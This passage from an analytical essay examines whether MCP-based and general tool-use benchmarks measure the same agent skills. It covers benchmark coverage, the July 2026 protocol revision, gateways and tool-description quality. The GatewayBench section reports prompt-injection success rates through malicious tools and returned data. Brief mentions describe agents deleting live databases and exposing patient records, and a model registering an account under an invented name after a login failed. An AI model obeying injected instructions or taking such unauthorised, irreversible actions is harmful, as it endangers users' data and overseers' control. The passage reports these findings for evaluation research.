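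These engineers were writing about how to build applications. The claim that the older benchmarks are therefore good enough is based on how those benchmarks work, and the engineers did not make it.

The history gives that argument some support. API-Bank made models search for tools in 2023, and ToolBench called web services run by outside developers, so tool discovery and outside servers both predate MCP. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* compares MCP with even older research, in which dialogue systems worked from written descriptions of services. Even state, one of Guo and colleagues' three differences, now reaches the model as a handle. Soria Parra and Delimarsky say this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it to other tools.

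Besides functions, MCP servers can offer resources, which are data to read, and prompts, which are reusable instructions. But some clients turn these into functions too. The library mcp-use, for example, presents each resource to Anthropic's models as a function with no arguments.

A server can also ask the user for a missing detail in the middle of a call. The tour company's server might need a phone number. The client can show the user a form and repeat the call with the answer, without involving the model. In τ-bench the agent has to ask such questions itself, so MCP can leave the model with less to do in such cases.

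The argument is weaker on difficulty, because two tests can measure the same skill at very different levels. A model that chooses well from the short list of tools in an API-Bank dialogue may choose badly from a list of 500. The strongest version of the view is that a general benchmark of similar difficulty would work as well as an MCP benchmark, which is a narrower claim than that the existing general benchmarks are enough.

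### Shell commands, code and skills

Some engineers go further and argue that many agents don't need MCP. An agent that can run commands or write programs can reach most software directly, so an MCP benchmark covers only one form of deployment.

Ronacher (2025), in *Tools: Code Is All You Need*, argues that MCP tools take up too much of the model's context, and that they are hard to combine because every result has to pass through the model on its way to the next tool. Ronacher suggests doing a GitHub task through the MCP server and then again with the command-line program, and expects the second to be quicker and use less context, but gives no measurements. Ronacher also concedes that a script can't easily replace a browser tool when the agent has to read an unfamiliar page before each click.

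Zechner (2025), in *What if you don't need MCP at all?*, reports that two popular MCP servers for controlling a browser have 21 and 26 tools, with definitions that take up 13,700 and 18,000 tokens. He replaced the servers with a few short scripts and a 225-token file explaining how to run them, which is 60 to 80 times shorter than the tool definitions. The scripts do much less than the servers, so the comparison is partly between a small toolset and a large one. In earlier tests, he found that either approach can be efficient if the developer takes care.

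His file works much like a skill, which is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads only when it needs them. Anthropic introduced skills in 2025. In December of that year, Willison (2025) reported in *Agent Skills* that the company had made the format an open standard.

Varda and Pai keep MCP but change how the model uses it. Their software converts the servers' tools into a programming interface and gives the model a single tool that runs code. For the Lisbon errand, the model might write:

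```javascript
const sat = await codemode.get_forecast(
  { city: "Lisbon", date: "2027-05-15" });
const day = sat.rain ? "2027-05-16" : "2027-05-15";
const booking = await codemode.book_tour(
  { tour: "walking", date: day });
console.log(booking.confirmation);
```

The model receives only the confirmation number that the last line prints, not the forecast. But to write `sat.rain`, it needs the result's format in advance, so the `outputSchema` that the simple client ignored is now useful.

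Varda and Pai report that agents can handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way, but they publish no scores. They suggest that models have seen far more real code than tool calls. Carey notes in a second Cloudflare post, *Code Mode*, that Anthropic arrived at the same technique independently. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the company turns the technique on by default in its portals, which combine several MCP servers behind one address.

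Willison lost interest in MCP because an agent with a terminal was more flexible, and in October 2025 he published a post titled "Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP". By July 2026, he was more worried about what else such an agent could do. A shell with internet access is risky and needs a strong model, while small models that run on a laptop can use MCP tools reasonably well. He also finds it easier to work out what could go wrong when an agent has a fixed list of tools, and plans to use MCP for sensitive applications. The July revision had made the protocol simpler to work with, and he built three MCP projects that week.

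Another advantage of MCP is that it gives the application a standard way to log in without showing the model the credentials. Richardson (2026), for example, wanted Claude to read a ticket in Zendesk, a customer support system, without putting a password or access key into the conversation.

Safety and login are good reasons to deploy MCP, but neither requires a new skill from the model, so they fit the view that the protocol is invisible to it. The popularity of code and shell commands is harder to reconcile with that view. It weakens the case for API-Bank as much as the claim that MCP benchmarks represent how people use agents, because API-Bank doesn't test whether a model can write a program that combines tools.

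### How clients and servers change what the model reads

The last column of the table depends on the client. Model Context Protocol states that the protocol doesn't dictate how applications use models or manage the context they receive.

The tutorial's sample code, which comes in Python and TypeScript versions, shows how much the choice of client can matter. The Python client labels a tool's result as a tool result and includes the error flag. The TypeScript client sends the result as an ordinary user message without the flag, then leaves the tools out of the next request. Neither client could complete the Lisbon errand with any model. Both can fetch the forecast, but the Python client then ignores the call to `book_tour`, and the TypeScript client gives the model no way to make one. These are teaching examples, and a real application would keep looping until the model had finished, but a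 few lines of client code like these could make a model fail a benchmark.

Clients also rewrite definitions. According to its documentation, the conversion library toolschema moves rules such as a minimum text length from the argument format to the description for Anthropic's models. When it exports tools for MCP, it copies shared parts of a definition to each place that refers to them, because Claude Desktop and VS Code Copilot don't follow the references.

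The biggest change is often to the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* recommends that clients stop loading every definition once the definitions fill a set share of the model's context, for example 1% to 5%. By Zechner's count, the smaller browser server alone takes up 6.8% of Claude's context. Above the limit, the client gives the model a search tool, which may match keywords, compare embeddings or use a second model to choose. *Let MCP tools stay deferred* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads only the tools' names at first and fetches a full definition when the model needs it.

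A tool search can return several tools. In an example from a talk by Carey, published by AI Engineer (2026), a search adds about 2,100 tokens of tool definitions to the context, but only about 500 are for the tool the agent uses. API-Bank's search returned a single tool, so its models never had to choose from a list of results.

A client could shorten a list of plain functions in the same way, as someone who thinks the protocol is invisible might point out. But developers probably have hundreds of functions much less often when they write their own than when they connect to other people's servers. A benchmark that always shows the model a short, fixed list can't test how well a client's search works.

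Servers also return longer and messier results than many of the older tests do. *DADL* (2026) points out that MCP leaves each server to shape and paginate its own responses. It also reports that most servers are thin wrappers around existing web APIs. Those APIs are often a poor fit for agents. Richardson notes, for example, that Zendesk's wasn't designed to save tokens.

*Client best practices* gives the example of an agent that must find the past hour's error logs and file a ticket for each distinct error. With direct calls, thousands of log entries may pass through the model. In the guide's illustration, a chain of direct calls uses more than 100,000 tokens, while a script that does the same work takes about 200 tokens and returns a summary of about 15. API-Bank's tax tool, by contrast, returns one number. ToolBench used responses from real services, but its designers removed endpoints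 that returned raw HTML.

Long results are a reason to doubt that a high score on API-Bank carries over to working servers. They don't show that the protocol causes the difficulty, because an agent would find them just as hard to read if they came from plain functions.

### Two predictions

If the protocol is invisible to the model, changing only the protocol should have little effect on pass rates. A team could test this by running the same tasks with the same tool code, definitions and client, both over MCP and with plain functions. The team would also have to keep the tool names identical, since some clients add the server's name to each one, and shorten long results in the same way. The pass rates should then differ no more than they would between two sets of runs with the same setup. A gap of several points that persisted over many runs would be strong evidence against the view.

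If this view is right, models should also rank in roughly the same order on general and MCP benchmarks, even if the scores on the two are far apart. If three models scored 90%, 80% and 70% on a general test and 45%, 38% and 30% on an MCP test, a company could still use the general test to choose the best model. If the MCP scores were instead 30%, 45% and 38%, a company that relied on the general test would choose the model that did worst on the MCP test.

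Rankings are weaker evidence than a controlled swap, because strong models tend to do well on almost any test, whether or not the tests measure the same skill. Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to MCP. ToolLLaMA slightly outscored ChatGPT on the original ToolBench but fell far behind GPT-3.5 on the repaired version, and neither version used MCP.

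## The view that both kinds of benchmark leave out the running of servers

An agent can choose the right tool and call it correctly, and the task can still fail because a login has expired. If the confirmation of a booking gets lost, the client may send the request again and book twice. Anyone who runs an MCP server has to plan for such faults, but they also occur with plain functions. If these faults are the main difference between a test and a deployment, whether a benchmark includes them matters more than whether it is a general or an MCP benchmark.

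Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, uses a shopping cart to explain how production differs from a demonstration. In a demonstration, one user on one machine adds a few items and the work looks finished. In production, a dozen agents use the server at once, the cart has to persist from one call to the next, and one customer's agent must never reach another customer's cart. Kearns writes for people who run servers and doesn't discuss benchmarks, but a benchmark could include most of the conditions in the guide.

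The Lisbon errand could run into many of these problems. The user's permission for the tour company's server might expire between the forecast and the booking. The forecast service might reject a call because other agents at the same company have used up the hourly limit. A gateway, a program between the agents and many servers, might not show the model the booking tool. The tour company might rename that tool overnight. The user might have both a work account and a private one. A tour description written by a stranger might contain instructions aimed at the agent.

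### What deployed tools do

It is safe to run a forecast tool twice but not a booking tool, so how much these faults matter depends on what deployed tools do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. The last group's share of use rose from 27% to 65% over the period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

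Most of these tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files, though Stein also found rapid growth in tools for financial transactions. The paper mentions agents that deleted live databases and exposed patient records, and notes that they could do so only because they had tools for irreversible actions.

Stein measured use by download counts, which covered 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools. The counts don't show whether anyone called a tool after downloading it, and they leave out servers that companies keep private. The shift from 27% to 65% is still large enough to take seriously.

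Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, but coding makes up only 22% of the tasks in *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks on 36 working servers. A benchmark doesn't have to match average use, but its overall score may be weak evidence of how well agents do the work that most downloaded tools are for. Cohere (2026) later counted 696,291 tools on public servers in May 2026. Cohere searched seven directories and Stein searched only two sources, so the difference between their counts doesn't measure growth.

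### The revision of July 2026

Under the previous version of MCP, a client and a server began with a handshake, during which the server could issue a session ID. The client attached this ID to every later request, and the server could use it to track which cart or browser window belonged to which agent. This was awkward for operators who ran several copies of a server to handle more traffic, because they had to either send all requests in a session to the same copy or have the copies share a store of sessions.

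The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and sessions, so any copy of a server can answer any request. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists these removals and many smaller changes. The last column below is based on how a typical client works.

| What changed | How it works now | Would the model notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake | Each request carries its own version information | No |
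| Sessions | A tool returns a handle, which the model passes back | Yes |
| Questions during a call | The client gets the answer and repeats the call | Only through the final result |
| Tool lists | Each list states how long it stays fresh | Only if the list is out of date |
| Argument formats | Definitions may use all of JSON Schema | Yes, if a server uses the new features |
| Authorization | Clients check more carefully who issued a login | Only if the login fails |

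With handles, the tour company's server might offer a `hold_place` tool that returns a `hold_id`, and a `confirm_booking` tool that takes the `hold_id` as an argument. The server's developer then has to decide how long a hold lasts and how to clear abandoned ones, because no session timeout will clear them. Kearns also warns that a handle is not proof of permission. The server has to check on every call that the hold belongs to the user whose agent sent the `hold_id`, or one customer could confirm another's place.

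The new freshness period for tool lists saves clients from fetching the same list repeatedly. If the tour company sets it to an hour and removes a tool ten minutes after a client fetches the list, the client may keep offering that tool to the model for another 50 minutes. Clients can avoid this by subscribing to change notices. Servers should also return their tools in the same order each time, which lets model providers reuse earlier processing of the prompt and makes long lists cheaper.

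The authorization changes concern the services that check a user's identity and issue credentials to the client. One client may deal with many such services, so before completing a login it must now check the issuer's name if the reply includes one. It must also use each set of credentials only with the service that issued them, and register again if a server switches to a different service. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorization. All of this happens in the client and the services around it, and the model receives at most an error message.

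### One call that needs a confirmation

Suppose the user asks the assistant to cancel the Lisbon tour, and cancelling costs 20 euros. The model writes one call to `cancel_booking`, and the client sends it. Because of the fee, the server replies with a question instead of a result. In simplified form:

```json
{
  "resultType": "input_required",
  "inputRequests": {
    "confirm": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
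      "params": { "message": "Cancel the tour? The fee is 20 euros." }
    }
  },
  "requestState": "b7Qx..."
}
```

The rest follows the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*:

1. The client shows the question to the user, who agrees.
2. The client sends the `cancel_booking` call again with the same arguments and a new request number. It adds the user's answer and an exact copy of `requestState`.
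3. The server reads the answer, cancels the tour and returns an ordinary result.
4. The client passes that result to the model.

The server can put everything it needs for the second request into `requestState`, so a different copy of the server can handle that request. Anyone who controls the client could alter this text, so the server must verify it if it affects permissions or what the tool does. The specification also recommends that the text identify the user and the original request, and expire quickly.

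The model made one call and received one result without seeing the question. Benchmarks usually run without a person to ask, so the developer has to decide how the question gets answered. A simulated customer like the one in τ-bench could answer it, or the harness could always return yes. If the harness passed the question to the model, the agent would be confirming its own action.

The connection may also break during the second request, so that the reply is lost after the server has cancelled the tour and charged the fee. Before July, a client could reconnect and receive the messages it had missed. Now it has to send the request again as a new one. That might do no harm with a cancellation, but a repeated booking takes two places on the tour.

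The checks on `requestState` limit how long someone can reuse it, but don't guarantee that it works only once. A server that needs this guarantee has to enforce it itself, for example by refusing to confirm the same hold twice. TinyFish's company newsletter *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes guidance from the US National Security Agency that idempotency, meaning that repeating a call has no further effect, "is not directly enforced by MCP".

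### What needs to be run again

MCP-AgentBench and MCPMark date from 2025, and the published scores for MCP-Atlas reflect its servers as of May 2026, so all three ran on earlier versions of the protocol. For a simple lookup such as a forecast, the model still receives the same tool definition and result. There is no reason to expect different scores on such tasks, although the developers should check that their software still connects.

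Teams should rerun tasks in which the model now has to do something different. MCPMark, by Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), includes tasks in which an agent controls a browser. If the browser server's developers replace a hidden session with a `browser_id`, the model will have to pass that identifier in every call. This may be easy for models, but the old scores don't measure it. Fewer MCP-AgentBench tasks need rerunning because its servers are stateless.

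Testing tools that ask for confirmation also requires new runs. A server may ask for confirmation only if the client has declared that it can handle such requests, so an older harness would never receive one. The server's developer has to decide whether the tool then refuses to act or goes ahead without asking. The same model could therefore pass a cancellation task in one harness and fail it in another.

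A tool definition can now offer alternative sets of arguments or refer to shared parts. A model provider that supports only some of JSON Schema may reject such a definition, which could bring back the problem that kept Gemini out of half of MCP-AgentBench's runs.

Both versions will be in use for some time. Anthropic was still rolling out support for the new version across its products on the day of the release (*Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announced two releases a year, starting on 30 March 2027. Many changes will not affect the model, but researchers should at least publish the protocol version with their scores.

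### What five benchmarks cover

The table marks only what the benchmarks' papers document, so a dash is not proof that a benchmark lacks something.

| Condition | API-Bank | ToolBench | MCP-AgentBench | MCP-Atlas | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that change later results | Small databases | – | Left out | Git and other servers | All five environments |
| Login | Model exchanges a password for a token | – | – | – | Login page in a browser task |
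| Rate limits and temporary faults | – | Live services, which can fail | – | Live services with both | – |
| Gateway | – | – | One router for all servers | – | – |
| Personal or company accounts | Invented users | – | – | Company data in Notion | Notion and GitHub workspaces |
| Lost reply that leads to a repeated action | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tool list that changes during a task | – | – | – | – | – |
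| Question to the user during a call | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hostile content | – | – | – | – | – |

API-Bank is older than MCP but covers more of these conditions than MCP-AgentBench, so using the protocol doesn't by itself make a test resemble deployment. However, a typical MCP login doesn't involve the model, so a model that fails API-Bank's login step may have no trouble with a deployed server.

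MCP-Atlas comes closest to covering rate limits and temporary faults because it calls live services. Bandi and colleagues attribute about 10% of the failures they diagnosed to poor recovery from errors. But live services fail unpredictably, so one model's run may include a fault that another's does not. A harness that caused the same fault at the same point in every run would allow a fairer comparison.

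MCPMark covers state most thoroughly, since its tasks create, change and delete things in every environment. The harness resets each environment after a task, which is good practice for a test, but a deployed agent has to work with whatever its earlier runs left behind.

### GatewayBench

*GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests seven gateways, six of them open source. Four are "flattened", meaning they pass the full list of tools to the model. The other three are "hierarchical", meaning they give the model a few search tools that it must use to find the rest. The main experiments use simulated customer management, finance and travel systems. Each agent gets 150 ordinary tasks and 300 in which someone tries to make it do harm, and a program checks the final state of the system.

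To imitate a large company's collection of tools, the team added up to 1,500 tools that had nothing to do with the task. They drew these from 11,118 definitions on 251 MCP servers. The average success rates on ordinary tasks were:

| Agent | Flattened, no added tools | Flattened, 1,500 added | Hierarchical, no added tools | Hierarchical, 1,500 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 42.0% |
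| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's Agents SDK | 87.2% | 83.3% | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 with OpenClaw | 86.7% | 80.7% | 71.8% | 68.0% |

The largest effect is that GPT-5.1 handled the hierarchical gateways badly and GPT-5.4 handled them well. With a gateway called Enkrypt and no added tools, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 23.3% of tasks and GPT-5.4 on 86.7%. GPT-5.1 often failed to follow Enkrypt's search steps in order and called tools that didn't exist. Running GPT-5.1 in OpenClaw, a different harness, raised its success rate with Enkrypt to 63.3%. A benchmark with a short, fixed list of tools could easily miss these effects.

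Zheng and colleagues also emphasize that with GPT-5.4, the flattened gateways score about two points higher than the others when there are no added tools and about two points lower when there are 1,500. This is weak evidence because each gateway ran each of the 150 tasks only once, so a score near 85% has a margin of error of about 6 points. The flattened average also fell mainly because Lunar dropped 11 points and LiteLLM almost 5, while the other two flattened gateways hardly changed.

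The difference in token use and time is much clearer. With 1,500 added tools, GPT-5.4 processed about 233,000 tokens per turn behind a flattened gateway and under 13,000 behind a hierarchical one. Tasks took an average of 64 seconds with the flattened gateway and 39 seconds with the hierarchical one. With no added tools, the flattened gateways were faster, taking 21 seconds compared with 30, because the model didn't have to search.

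The added tools are probably easier to ignore than those in a real company. They only return errors, so Zheng and colleagues removed any server related to the task, since an agent might reasonably have tried it. A company is more likely to have two calendar tools, or three ways of searching for a customer. GatewayBench therefore measures the effect of a long list of tools better than the effect of having to choose between similar ones.

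### Hostile content

GatewayBench also tests security by measuring the attack success rate, the share of attack tasks on which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The harmful request comes from the user in direct attacks, while in indirect attacks it comes from a tool or from data the agent reads, without the user's knowledge.

Direct attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 44% to 45% of the time behind both flattened and hierarchical gateways. Indirect attacks succeeded 47% of the time behind flattened gateways and 31% behind hierarchical ones. GPT-5.4 did about equally well on ordinary tasks with both types, so the lower rate isn't simply due to a general failure to complete tasks. Some of GPT-5.1's low rates are due to such failure. Behind Enkrypt, only 11% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded, but it also failed most of its ordinary tasks.

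The advantage is almost entirely in resisting attacks that use a malicious tool. A hierarchical gateway shows the model fewer tools, so the model is less likely to read the malicious one. Both types of gateway pass on the data that tools return, and attacks through that data succeeded about equally often with each. Only 48 tasks tested attacks through returned data, too few to rule out a moderate difference. For the Lisbon user, a hierarchical gateway might keep the model from seeing a malicious tool, but it would probably do little about a malicious tour description.

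Other benchmarks deal only with security. According to Zheng and colleagues, MCPTox, MSB and MCP-SafetyBench measure how well agents resist harmful tools and content over MCP, while AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the security of tool-using agents more generally. None of the five benchmarks in the coverage table reports an attack success rate alongside its pass rate, so a company that wants both figures has to combine results from different tests, which often use different models and harnesses.

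### Personal accounts

A test that uses people's own accounts raises privacy problems, and other researchers couldn't repeat it. For *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead built copies of the tools. They set up test accounts on services such as Slack, Instagram and the office platform Lark, called the tools with both valid and invalid requests, and recorded the responses. A language model then wrote programs that imitate each tool, including its error messages. The programs read and update invented user profiles, so a calendar event that the agent creates is still there on the next call.

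The benchmark has 173 tasks, and the instructions leave out details that a person would leave out. One user is ill and asks the agent to tell a supervisor, Song Ke, without saying which messaging service to use. The agent should find Song Ke in Lark. In one run, it instead messaged an invented recipient through WeCom, another service. In another task, the agent had a colleague's phone number and had to look up the matching user identifier before scheduling a meeting. Weaker models often used the phone number as the identifier or made up an identifier.

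A model judge scores several checkpoints in each task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 38.7%, followed by GPT-5 with 37.0%. They scored above 80% on only 10% and 7% of tasks, respectively. In a check of 970 checkpoints from GPT-5's runs, the judge agreed with people 91.5% of the time, so errors by the judge explain little of the low scores.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 16.9%, below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wang and colleagues don't explain this odd result. One possible explanation is a fault in the connection, given Gemini's trouble with tool definitions in MCP-AgentBench.

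The simulated Lark tools correctly accepted or rejected 94% of 50 recorded calls to the real tools, compared with 58% for a version based only on the documentation. This is a good result, and it shows that documentation alone is a poor basis for a simulator. But the test covered only one of the 12 personal servers, and the team that ran it also chose the calls.

MCP-Persona still doesn't test login, because the team created the accounts and access tokens in advance so that the tools would work reliably. The benchmark tests whether an agent can navigate a person's data, but not how it responds to losing access partway through a task.

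### Tests of the software

The Model Context Protocol project has its own conformance tests to check whether software follows the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026), a proposed change to the standard can't become final until the tests include a matching scenario. The project also uses the tests to grade its official development kits.

These tests involve no agent and don't measure whether a user got what they wanted. In the cancellation example, a conformance test could check that the client copies `requestState` exactly and gives the second request a new number, but not whether the agent cancelled the right tour. The two kinds of test are still useful together, because if a client has passed a conformance test, researchers have less reason to suspect it when an agent fails.

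### Duties of the operator and skills of the model

A defender of the existing benchmarks could reply that most of these conditions aren't the model's responsibility. The model can't verify who issued a login, choose how long a tool list stays fresh or make a server recognize a repeated booking. Kearns's checklist is for the people who run servers. An engineer can test whether a server rejects an expired handle by sending it one. Adding a language model to that test would only make it slower and less predictable.

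I expect few engineers would disagree with the reply on authorization and caching. It is weaker where an operator's decision changes the model's work. The operator chooses the gateway, but Enkrypt was a reasonable choice for GPT-5.4 and a terrible one for GPT-5.1.

Kearns gives a case from GitHub in which the responsibility is shared. An automated job only had to look at changes in local files, but the agent called a tool for searching repositories 342 times in one run, which was 58% of its tool calls. The operator could fix this by removing the tool, though a better model wouldn't have called it.

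Some faults also leave the model with a decision. If a login fails, the agent can ask the user to log in again, or it can register a new account under an invented name, as GPT-3.5-turbo did in API-Bank. If a booking call times out, the agent can look for an existing booking before it tries again. A benchmark could test the second case by letting the booking go through, hiding the reply and telling the model that the call timed out. The agent would pass if a program then found exactly one booking in the database. The harness would have to stop the client from resending the call automatically, since an automatic resend would test the server instead of the agent. This test would work equally well with MCP or plain functions.

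## Does reaching tools through the protocol change the model's task?

If the protocol is invisible to the model, the Lisbon forecast tool should work equally well as a plain function and as part of an MCP server. Several experiments come close to testing this, but each changes something besides how the model reaches the tool. The clearest effects in these experiments come from how developers divide and describe their tools, which harness they use, and how many tools the model sees, all of which can vary without MCP.

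### Direct calls, command lines and no tools at all

Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Report on MCP Servers*, compared seven MCP servers for web search with two search services that the model reaches by function call. The same model answered questions from a set of 300 with each service, and another model judged the answers. The results for eight of the nine services were:

| Service | Route | Accuracy | Input tokens |
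|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Web Search | MCP | 64.3% | 4,060 |
| Firecrawl | MCP | 58.3% | 1,727 |
| Qwen Web Search | Function call | 55.5% | 1,150 |
| Tavily | MCP | 48.0% | 2,442 |
| Brave Search | MCP | 46.6% | 5,802 |
| Quark Search | Function call | 46.0% | 1,142 |
| Exa | MCP | 15.0% | 2,475 |
| DuckDuckGo | MCP | 13.6% | 1,719 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that MCP brings no noticeable improvement over function calls. Their results for the two function calls fall in the middle of the range, but these calls use different search services from the MCP servers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the protocol. The protocol also had little chance to affect how the model requested searches, because the prompt told it to write each one between the same two markers, whichever service ran it.

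The results the model read afterwards did differ. For one question, the model had to name the film that won the composer Hans Zimmer a Grammy in the year he first worked with the director Michael Bay. Brave returned ten page titles with short descriptions, and the model named the wrong film. Another MCP server, BochaAI, returned a summary that named *Crimson Tide*. The model repeated that title and passed, although its answer also repeated the summary's false claim that Zimmer made the film with Bay.

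*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more discouraging result. It tested six models on existing exams and programming problems, with and without access to 30 sets of MCP tools, such as web search and Wikipedia. With the tools, accuracy was 9.5% lower on average, and the number of input tokens was 3.25 to 236.5 times as large. The average may overstate the harm, because the scores in the paper's table give a drop of about 14% for programming, not the 17% stated in its text.

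This experiment compares having tools with not having them, so it can't show whether function calls would have done better. Many of the tasks also give tools little chance to help. A model that can already write a short Python function gains little from searching a programming forum, but the prompts told it to use the tools. Qwen-2.5's score fell from 79% to 38% on MBPP, a set of such problems, while GPT-4's rose from 39% to 65% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems.

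Tools that suit the task can reverse the result. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave MCP tools to agents that otherwise operate a computer through its screen, and most models then completed more tasks in fewer steps.

Two experiments from 2026 compare MCP with a command line. Both control the task more tightly, though this isn't quite the right comparison either. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same capabilities through both. With MCP, Qwen3-14B needed more model calls per task in ALFWorld, a simulated household (57.1 compared with 46.9), and fewer in WebShop, a simulated online shop (9.6 compared with 14.2). MCP runs used over 20% more tokens in total in ALFWorld and about half as many in WebShop. Because the effect changes direction between the two sets of tasks, it is poor evidence that the protocol itself makes work harder or easier.

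*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) used seven harnesses, five models and a single software task. In one harness, GLM-5.2 finished the task in every run with both the command line and MCP, using about 278,000 tokens with the command line and 260,000 with MCP. In three other harnesses, it used 46,000, 132,000 and 232,000 tokens with MCP. Token use therefore differed by 7% between the command line and MCP, and almost sixfold between harnesses. Two other models always finished the task over MCP in two of the harnesses, but in only a quarter of runs in a third harness. One task is a very small sample, but these differences are large enough that benchmarks should account for the harness.

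A skill that models learn from MCP but not from plain functions would be another kind of evidence. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MCPDisCo* that training on MCP tasks helps with ordinary tool calls, but training on ordinary calls doesn't prepare a model for MCP. Their trained model did better on MCP-Atlas than both its untrained version and models trained on ordinary tool calls. On GAIA, a general test for AI assistants, it beat two models trained on ordinary calls at the two easier levels, but beat its untrained version only at the easiest.

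Du and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't separate the effect of the MCP data from the effect of their training method. The extra skill they have in mind is finding a suitable server before choosing a tool. API-Bank's models already had to search for tools in 2023, so a team could probably teach much of that skill without MCP.

### One program divided into four sets of tools

MCP leaves it to the server's developer to decide how many tools to make out of a program. To lock a front door, a model might have to write any of these calls:

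```
lock_door(door="front")
smart_home_control(action="lock", target="front door")
smart_home(action="lock", target="front door")
```

In *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark*, Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's performance depends on how a program is divided into tools. They wrote 81 tasks in nine settings, including smart homes, farms and warehouses. They divided each setting's program into tools in four ways, keeping the user's request and the underlying data the same. Nine models small enough to run on a local machine attempted every version of each task three times, for a total of 8,748 runs.

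| Tools the model sees | Tasks completed | Correct arguments | Runs without any call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10, one for each operation | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4, one for each kind of work | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2, one to read and one to change things | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 for everything | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

Four tools worked best for eight of the nine models. With one tool for each operation, the model has to choose among more tools and often make more calls. A single tool removes that choice, but the model then has to specify the whole operation in the arguments. In more than a quarter of the single-tool runs, the model made no call, though its output sometimes described the job as finished.

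The four broader tools may do better partly because they require fewer calls, which gives the model fewer chances to fail. A request to put a house into night security mode, for example, takes three calls with these tools, eight with single-operation tools and five with either of the other versions.

Paschalides and colleagues also argue that good design can matter more than a model's size, because Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, did better with four tools than GPT-OSS, with 20.9 billion, did with an unsuitable set. This pair is a weak example because Llama 3.2 also won when both models had four tools, by 61% to 44%. More than half of GPT-OSS's runs ended in an error, mostly because of badly formed calls.

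Every version in this experiment used MCP, and a developer could divide plain functions in the same four ways. The seven-point gain from using four tools is therefore an effect of server design. The gain may be smaller for the best current models, which are far larger than any model tested.

Luo and colleagues found a larger effect in a database test. With their ordinary PostgreSQL server, the model had to write queries in SQL, the standard database language. A redesigned server accepted questions in plain language and used a second model to translate them into SQL. Accuracy rose from 58.5% to 80.1%, and the main model's input fell from about 6,900 tokens to 435. On a MySQL database, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The second model was trained to write SQL, so the gain comes from its help as well as from the simpler tool.

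### Descriptions written by strangers

For *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gathered 10,831 MCP servers and had a language model compare the tools' descriptions with their code. The model flagged 7,894 cases of repeated tool names, 3,449 in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, and 3,093 in which it didn't explain what the tool returns.

The team then kept the code fixed and changed only the descriptions. Across 1,000 requests to ten types of server, GPT-4o mini chose a tool 17.8% of the time when the description made the tool's purpose clear, compared with 6.2% when it didn't. Accurate descriptions raised the rate from 7.1% to 15.9%. Removing clutter from the descriptions made little difference.

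In another test, the model chose between five existing servers that do the same job. Wang and colleagues had rewritten one server's descriptions, and the model chose that server 72% of the time. They compare this with the 20% expected from random choice, not with how often the model chose that server before the rewrite.

These rates measure how often a server was selected, not how often the task succeeded. All five servers could do the job, so a user might get the same answer from any of them. The experiment also replaced every tool's name with a random identifier, so it couldn't measure the effect of repeated names, the most common fault in the survey.

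Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, studied whole tasks. According to MCP Playground's *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken*, they examined 856 tools on 103 servers and found at least one fault in 97.1% of the descriptions. Fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points. TianPan.co's *Tool Docstring Archaeology* (2026) reports that results got worse in 16.67% of cases, so longer descriptions are not always a safe fix.

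A plain function can have an equally bad description, though a company can easily correct descriptions it wrote itself. Benchmarks with carefully edited definitions leave out bad descriptions, whether or not they use MCP.

### What 500 definitions cost

Suppose an assistant has 500 tools and each definition takes 200 tokens. The definitions then fill

500 × 200 = 100,000 tokens

of the model's context, which is half of a 200,000-token limit, before the user has typed anything. The client sends them again with every model call, so a task with ten calls processes a million tokens of definitions. Providers can reuse earlier processing to make this cheaper, but the definitions still take up the space.

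A client with a search tool might instead fetch five definitions at a time. Three searches would add 3,000 tokens to the context, plus the short definition of the search tool. However, searching requires some extra model calls and might miss the right tool.

The figure of 200 tokens per tool is realistic. In MCPVerse, a set of more than 220 tools takes up about 44,000 tokens, or roughly 200 each, and the full set of 552 averages about 266. Token use varies widely between applications, from 100 to 55,000 tokens according to *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026). Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* mentions that Zapier has a catalogue of 30,000 tools. At 200 tokens each, their definitions would take up six million tokens.

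The arithmetic is the same for 500 plain functions.

### How models cope with long lists

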